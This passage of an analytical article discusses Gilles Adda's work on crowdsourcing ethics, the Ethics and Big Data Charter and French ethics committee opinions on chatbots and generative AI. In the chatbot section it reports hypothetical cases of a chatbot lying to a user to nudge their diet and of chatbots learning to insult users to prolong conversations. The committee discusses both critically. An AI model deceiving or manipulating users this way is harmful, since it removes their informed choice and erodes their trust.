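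A harder objection is that a worker who needs two dollars an hour is worse off if ethical researchers take their tasks elsewhere. By 2014, Amazon seemed to have stopped accepting workers from outside the United States because of concerns about fraud and quality. That would have done the most harm to the Indian workers whose dependence on the money worried the critics. Adda and his co-authors accepted that crowdsourcing could help people kept out of ordinary jobs by disability or distance, and they didn't call for an end to it. They wanted laws and research funders to set its terms. This answers part of the objection, but they didn't work out how higher pay would affect the amount of work available.

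### The Ethics and Big Data Charter

Their later papers never describe the label as something that learned societies award. Instead, two of the societies, ATALA for language processing and AFCP for speech, wrote a questionnaire with an industry association, Aproged, and the business cluster Cap Digital. *The Ethics and Big Data Charter* asks data producers to fill it in, sign it and send it out with their data. Couillault led the group, and the other writers were Adda, Christelle Ayache, Fort, Pierre-Olivier Gibert, François Hanat and Hugues de Mazancourt.

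After some basic details, the questions cover three subjects:

- **Traceability.** Where do the data come from, and how has anyone altered them? What skills did the workers have, what contract did they work under, and how did the producer pay them? For crowdsourced data, the producer must also name the platform, the amount paid and the criteria for choosing workers. If the data concern identifiable people, the producer must explain how they gave their consent. There are also detailed questions about quality checks, and a producer who made none has to explain why.
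- **Intellectual property.** Under which licence is the dataset available? Does it respect the licences of any older data it includes, and do the people who worked on it have rights of their own?
- **Specific laws.** Do special rules apply, for example to health or financial data, and does the producer comply with them?

The charter sets no minimum wage, so a producer who paid a dollar an hour could answer every question honestly and sign it. The charter's effect therefore depends on whether funders and users read the answers and act on them. Fort and Couillault (2013) reported in *La Charte Éthique et Big Data* that Cap Digital had adopted the charter and that they had proposed it to the research funder ANR and to the culture ministry's French-language office. By 2014 some French funders were using it to select projects.

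In *Evaluating Corpora Documentation with regards to the Ethics and Big Data Charter*, Couillault, Fort, Adda and de Mazancourt (2014) then checked how many existing resources already answered these questions. They took the corpora, dictionaries and tools cited most often in papers at several major conferences. For each one, they read its website and one or two main articles, and marked whether they could find each piece of information.

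| Information | Share of resources that gave it | Resources counted |
|---|---|---|
| Contact person | 100% | all |
| Licence | 50% | all |
| Whether anyone had checked the quality | 38% | all |
| Workers' skills | 39% | those that involved human work (71% of the total) |
| Type of contract | 0% | same |
| Type of pay | 0% | same |
| Crowdsourcing platform | 67% | those described as crowdsourced (11% of the total) |
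| Amount paid to crowdworkers | 33% | same |

The most striking results are the two zeros, which mean that for none of these well-known resources did the makers report how they had employed or paid the people who worked on it. Pay was reported a little more often for crowdsourced data, though the percentages are all thirds, so they may come from only a handful of resources. Missing information doesn't prove bad treatment, since a university may have paid its annotators well and not thought to mention it.

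Such gaps spread, because 75% of the resources included material from older ones. In *Where the data are coming from?* (2014), Adda, Besacier, Couillault, Fort, Mariani and de Mazancourt warned that the problem would probably be ten times worse for big data, such as personal data from Twitter or Facebook. They didn't measure this, but their concern is understandable, because a research team that hires ten annotators can at least find out who they were, whereas nobody can easily trace who wrote millions of posts.

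### Bioethics and digital ethics

Adda kept writing on ethics with some of the same colleagues. *Gilles Adda* lists a 2016 article with Fort and Cohen on "truisms and taboos" in the ethics of language processing, and the proceedings of a 2020 workshop on the subject, which he edited with Maxime Amblard and Fort. By 2020 he belonged to both the CCNE, which deals with health and the life sciences, and the CNPEN, its digital counterpart.

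Adda compared bioethics and "cyberethics" in a chapter written with Christine Froidevaux, a computer scientist and fellow member of the CNPEN. It appeared in the CNPEN's *Pour une éthique du numérique* (2022), a collection in which members wrote under their own names. Bioethics traditionally relies on four principles: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and act justly. Froidevaux and Adda find that the two fields work in similar ways, and ask what is specific to each. They discuss the values an ethics committee needs, the questions the fields share, and those that belong to only one of them. They end with points that cyberethics still has to develop.

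Adda had already borrowed from medical research in 2010, when he and Mariani proposed that crowdsourcing projects go before something like an institutional review board, the kind of committee that approves research on human subjects in American universities. The charter's questions about informed consent come from the same tradition. But review boards exist mainly to protect research subjects. A Turker who transcribes a recording is doing a job, and also needs an employee's protections, such as a decent wage and a way to complain if it isn't paid.

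## What part did he play in France's ethics committees, and what did they recommend on AI?

Adda joined the CCNE, the ethics committee for health and life sciences, in December 2017. The CNRS had nominated him to replace Alice René. He later also sat on the CNPEN, a pilot committee for digital ethics that worked under the CCNE. He helped with its opinions on chatbots, health data and generative AI, but other members led the drafting of all three.

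### How the committees worked

In July 2019, the Prime Minister asked the CCNE's president to start work on the ethics of digital technology, beginning with chatbots, self-driving vehicles and AI in medical diagnosis. The CNPEN followed in December, with 27 members and the computer scientist Claude Kirchner as director. Its list of members includes lawyers, philosophers, an economist, a member of parliament and a co-founder of Mozilla Europe. The list gives no appointment date for Adda, but he was on the committee by 2020, so he was probably one of its first members.

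The committee could answer an outside request or choose a subject itself. According to the CNPEN's description of its procedures, a working group, sometimes with outside experts, then wrote a draft, which the full committee debated at its monthly meetings. The committee's opinions have no legal force.

Adda's name appears in the annexes of three opinions: the CNPEN's *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021), the CCNE and CNPEN's *Plateformes de données de santé* (2023) and the CNPEN's *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023).

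| Opinion | Adopted | Who led the drafting | Adda's listed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | September 2021 | Laurence Devillers, Alexei Grinbaum | Working group member |
| Health data platforms | February 2023 | Emmanuel Didier, Christine Froidevaux, Jérôme Perrin | Working group member |
| Generative AI | June 2023 | Raja Chatila, Laurence Devillers, Alexei Grinbaum | "Also contributed", listed apart from the working group |

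The members present adopted the first two unanimously, but the vote doesn't show who wrote which passage. Some ideas are easier to trace to the people who led the drafting. In 2022, for example, Grinbaum co-wrote a paper on the ethical need for watermarks in AI-generated text, a year before the committee recommended them.

A decree of May 2024 created a permanent successor, the CCNEN. In February 2025, President Macron appointed Kirchner to chair it, according to the CCNEN's *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025). The Journal officiel de la République française's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique* (2025) lists 20 other members, but not Adda. Six of the 20, including Chatila and Grinbaum, had served on the CNPEN. The CNRS nominated Annabelle Collin, whom the CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique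 du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025) describes as a professor of mathematics at Nantes.

Adda was still on the CCNE in February 2023. The CCNE (2024) later announced new members, including Roger Genet, former head of the health and safety agency ANSES, who was nominated by the CNRS. Genet may have taken Adda's seat.

### Health data

Adda was already a member of the CCNE when it published *Données massives et santé* (2019), its opinion on big data and health, though that doesn't show he worked on it. The committee argued that nobody can now say in advance which data are about health. For example, a phone's location may show regular visits to a specialist clinic, and card payments may show what its owner buys at the pharmacy. Together these can reveal an illness, even though neither is a medical record.

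Informed consent is difficult because people cannot meaningfully agree to uses that nobody has thought of yet. The committee therefore put more weight on checks after data collection: clear information, control over who gets access, and a "human guarantee". Under this guarantee, people answer for the quality of the data and the choice of algorithm, and check the results on independent data. The committee also said it would be unethical not to develop tools that could improve everyone's health.

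The 2023 joint opinion is about platforms that collect health data and give researchers the means to analyse them. The two committees regarded such data as attributes of a person, which nobody should trade unless they are anonymised. They added that no anonymisation method was certified at the time. Read strictly, the opinion would therefore allow very little trade in health data.

Their 21 recommendations include letting patients consent to types of project rather than to each one, and regularly telling them how researchers use their data. They also wanted patients to help run the platforms through associations, because individuals tend to take little interest. Companies that profit from public health data would sign a voluntary charter and return part of their profits. This charter, like the Ethics and Big Data Charter that Adda had helped write, would work only if companies cared about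 their reputations.

The opinion also recommended writing European data protection principles into contracts with foreign companies. An annex shows why this may not be enough. Microsoft hosted France's national platform, the Health Data Hub, and had promised by contract to keep the data in Europe. In October 2020, a judge at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, declined to suspend the platform but accepted that American authorities might still demand access to the data under American law.

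### Chatbots

The CNPEN finished its chatbot opinion more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Most commercial chatbots still followed scripts, but the committee already saw language models such as GPT-3 as a turning point. It had put 20 questions to the public and received 96 contributions, many from people with a background in law or computer science. It did not try to count the answers, which often differed widely. Some respondents thought people needed chatbots to seem human, while others wanted to stop chatbots from using the word "I".

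The committee saw three main tensions. People easily mistake a chatbot for a person and treat it as one; chatbots imitate human language and emotions; and the public knows little about what chatbots can do, including how they can manipulate people. The committee's 13 recommendations and 10 design principles are mostly meant to address these tensions.

People tend to attribute thoughts and feelings to anything that talks to them. This is often called the ELIZA effect, after a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by reusing its users' own words. The committee recommended telling people clearly that they are talking to a machine. It also recommended that manufacturers limit chatbots' human-like traits, because some users become attached to a chatbot even when they know what it is.

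The committee did not want to remove those traits entirely. Some psychiatric patients find it easier to trust a chatbot than a doctor, partly because they feel it doesn't judge them. The committee's main concern was that nobody should hold the machine responsible. Responsibility lies with the user, the developer, the people who select the training data and the manufacturer, in proportions that depend on the case. To help settle such cases, a chatbot should keep parts of its conversations as evidence. The committee acknowledged that this conflicts with privacy and left open how much to keep.

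**Emotion.** The committee recommended that developers use emotion detection and simulated empathy only as far as the chatbot's purpose requires. It gave the example of a "sad" chatbot, which could worsen one person's depression but relieve another's pain, so no general rule for or against sad chatbots would suit everyone.

**Manipulation.** If a user who hasn't exercised enough asks a chatbot to order fast food, the chatbot could refuse and pretend that the restaurant has run out, or it could explain the medical reasons against the meal. Both responses are meant to protect the user's health, but the lie takes away the chance to disagree. The committee accepted that nudging people towards a good choice isn't always wrong, but held that manipulation remains morally problematic however useful it is. It therefore recommended that manufacturers tell users if a chatbot is designed to influence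 their behaviour, obtain their consent and let them withdraw it at any time.

This works better for nudges than for lies. A user who has agreed that the chatbot may invent shortages has little reason to believe it when it reports one. Consent given once, months earlier, also doesn't help anyone recognise a nudge. The committee had asked in its questionnaire whether informed consent still makes sense when chatbots nudge people, and the recommendation doesn't really settle the question.

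Chatbots can also manipulate users without anyone intending it. Developers often measure success by how long users keep talking. If a chatbot learns from experience that people usually reply to insults, it may start insulting them because this keeps the conversation going. The committee asked manufacturers to prevent malicious manipulation and threats as far as possible, and to let users flag unwanted remarks so that developers could correct the system.

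**Imitating the dead.** A "deadbot" is a chatbot trained on a dead person's messages or recordings to talk like them. The committee discussed a young Canadian who had used GPT-3 to simulate conversations with his dead girlfriend. It compared this with a Japanese robot that wore a mask of the dead person's face, replayed only recorded speech and gestures, and stopped after 49 days, the traditional mourning period.

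The difference is that a language model produces new sentences. The girlfriend could have said them but never did, and it isn't clear who is responsible for them. An odd or offensive reply may also leave a mourner wondering whether it was a mistake or meant something. Consent is also a problem because the dead cannot withdraw it and their heirs may have no right to give it for them.

Some respondents found deadbots fascinating, while others thought they violated human dignity and wanted a ban. The committee recommended a wide public debate before any law. In the meantime, it said developers should respect the dignity of the dead and protect users' mental health, with rules on the dead person's consent, the reuse of data, the chatbot's name and vocabulary, and how long it runs. The limit on running time is probably the most useful of these, since the main worry is that a deadbot will disrupt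 mourning. But the committee didn't propose a specific limit, and periods of mourning vary widely between cultures.

### Generative AI

In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, the minister for digital affairs asked the CNPEN for an opinion on generative AI. The committee adopted it on 30 June, with ten recommendations on design and research and twelve on governance. The opinion focused on text, and therefore on large language models.

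**Training sources.** A language model learns which pieces of text tend to go together, not whether a statement is true. The committee quoted a conversation in which Google's LaMDA correctly denied that Yuri Gagarin had landed on the Moon, then said a few questions later that he had brought back lunar rock. It recommended that developers favour good sources, state openly how they choose them, and be wary of training on text from other models, since one model's errors could then pass into the next. Better sources would reduce some errors, but perhaps not the one about Gagarin, which a model could produce by mixing true statements about him and the Apollo missions.

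**Bias tests.** Developers should measure known biases with standardised, openly available tests, and publish the results when they release a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses). Adda had helped to run similar evaluation campaigns, but their organisers withheld the test answers. Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then do well on the test without being less biased elsewhere. Standard tests also miss biases that nobody has thought to look for.

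The committee asked developers to respect the diversity of languages and cultures, and to study how a dominant language affects what a model writes in other languages. It gave the example of BLOOM, an openly available model trained on 46 human languages. English made up 30% of BLOOM's training text and French 12.9%, and most other models had a much larger imbalance.

A model can write better in a language with little text, such as Swahili, by using what it has learned from other languages. But its performance in each language can fall as developers add more, and it may transfer English-language assumptions along with grammar. The committee wanted researchers to compare multilingual models with models trained on one language. This comparison is barely possible for the smallest languages, such as those Adda had worked on in BULB, because there isn't enough text in any one of them to train a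 model.

**Excessive control.** Developers add filters to block harmful outputs and pay people to rate answers to teach the model which ones to prefer. The committee noted that this process was neither transparent nor independently checked, and that filters could amount to censorship. It recommended that restrictions be proportionate to proven risks and that developers alter a model's language no more than necessary, "in particular for regulatory or ideological reasons".

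That is a reasonable warning, but it gives developers little help in deciding what to block. "Proven" risks are also an awkward standard for new models, because the committee warned that these models may behave unpredictably. The committee also recommended filters to make models seem less human, which would also alter their language.

The committee also noted that the people who rate answers are often badly paid, citing a report in *Time* about Kenyan workers who earned less than two dollars an hour. None of its 22 recommendations deals with their pay. Low pay was a central concern in Adda's work on crowdsourcing published under his name, so the committee's opinion is weak evidence of his own priorities.

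**Watermarks.** The committee called it a major ethical problem that readers cannot tell a machine's text from a person's. It recommended that developers build in a watermark and that the law require it. A watermark in text is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In one method the committee cited, the software uses each word to divide the possible next words at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, and slightly favours the green ones. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a program that knows the rule can detect it by counting the green words.

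Suppose a text has 200 words and 140 are green. A human author would use about 100 green words on average, and the chance of reaching 140 by luck is below one in ten million. In a text of only 10 words, however, a human author would use 7 or more green words about 17% of the time. The method therefore works only on fairly long texts, so the committee asked for watermarks only in those.

Rewording a text replaces many of the green words and weakens the mark. The committee admitted that no watermark is certain to work, but thought the law should require one anyway. It also wanted one detection program to recognise marks from every company, and accepted that it was hard to do this while making the marks resist tampering. A widely shared detector would help teachers check essays, as the committee hoped, but students who cheat could also use it to keep rewording an essay until it passed. The committee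 also supported openly released models, but people who run a model on their own computers can usually switch the watermark off.

### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The committee meant its 2023 opinion partly as a contribution to the debate on the EU's AI Act, which the European institutions were still negotiating. The final Act, adopted in 2024, follows some of its recommendations more closely than others:

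| What the committee recommended | What the AI Act says |
|---|---|
| Tell people that they are talking to a machine | Required, unless it is obvious |
| Require watermarks | Providers must mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible |
| Treat marketed foundation models as high-risk | Separate rules for "general-purpose AI models" |
| Publish the results of bias tests | No general duty to publish them |

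The European Commission had already proposed the first of these rules in April 2021, so the committee can't take credit for it. The rule on marking is closer to a success for the committee, although many others were asking for the same thing. It is more flexible than the committee's proposal, since companies can use methods other than watermarks, such as information attached to a file.

The committee's position differs most clearly from the Act on what counts as high-risk. Under the Act, a system is high-risk mainly because of what people use it for. A chatbot that writes poems is not high-risk, but a program that ranks job applicants generally is, even if both use the same model. The committee wanted the model itself to be classed as high-risk once it was on the market. Its best argument is that a flaw in a foundation model can spread to every product built on it. But the poetry chatbot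 would then have been subject to much the same duties as the recruitment program.

The rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, are a compromise. Developers must document their models, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must also test for those risks and reduce them. Open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose the greatest risks. This is fairly close to the position of the committee, which wanted to keep free, non-commercial models out of the high-risk category but still subject to some obligations.

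### How its technical claims have held up

In 2023, the committee doubted that ever larger models would perform better. It pointed out that Google had given PaLM 2 fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) than its predecessor, which had 540 billion. It suggested that small models might do well on specialised tasks.

The great improvement in models since then doesn't refute the committee's doubt, which was about size alone, because developers have also used better data, new training methods and more computing time for each answer. Leading companies rarely publish the size of their models, so outsiders can't easily separate these causes. The doubt fits poorly with another part of the opinion, which says that some abilities appear only in very large models. If so, making a model larger could bring gains that nobody would have predicted from smaller ones.

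The committee's view of artificial general intelligence has held up less well. It called the goal of matching or surpassing human intelligence an unreachable horizon that distracted people from concrete problems. Those problems were real, but after three more years of rapid progress, the claim that the goal is unreachable is much harder to defend.

The chatbot opinion and the generative AI opinion also contain a mistake about transformers, the neural networks behind these models. They say that a transformer learns patterns in text regardless of word order, which is true only of its central mechanism, attention, taken by itself. The original transformer added information about each word's position, without which it could not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". The mistake doesn't affect the recommendations, and the annexes don't show who wrote the passages.
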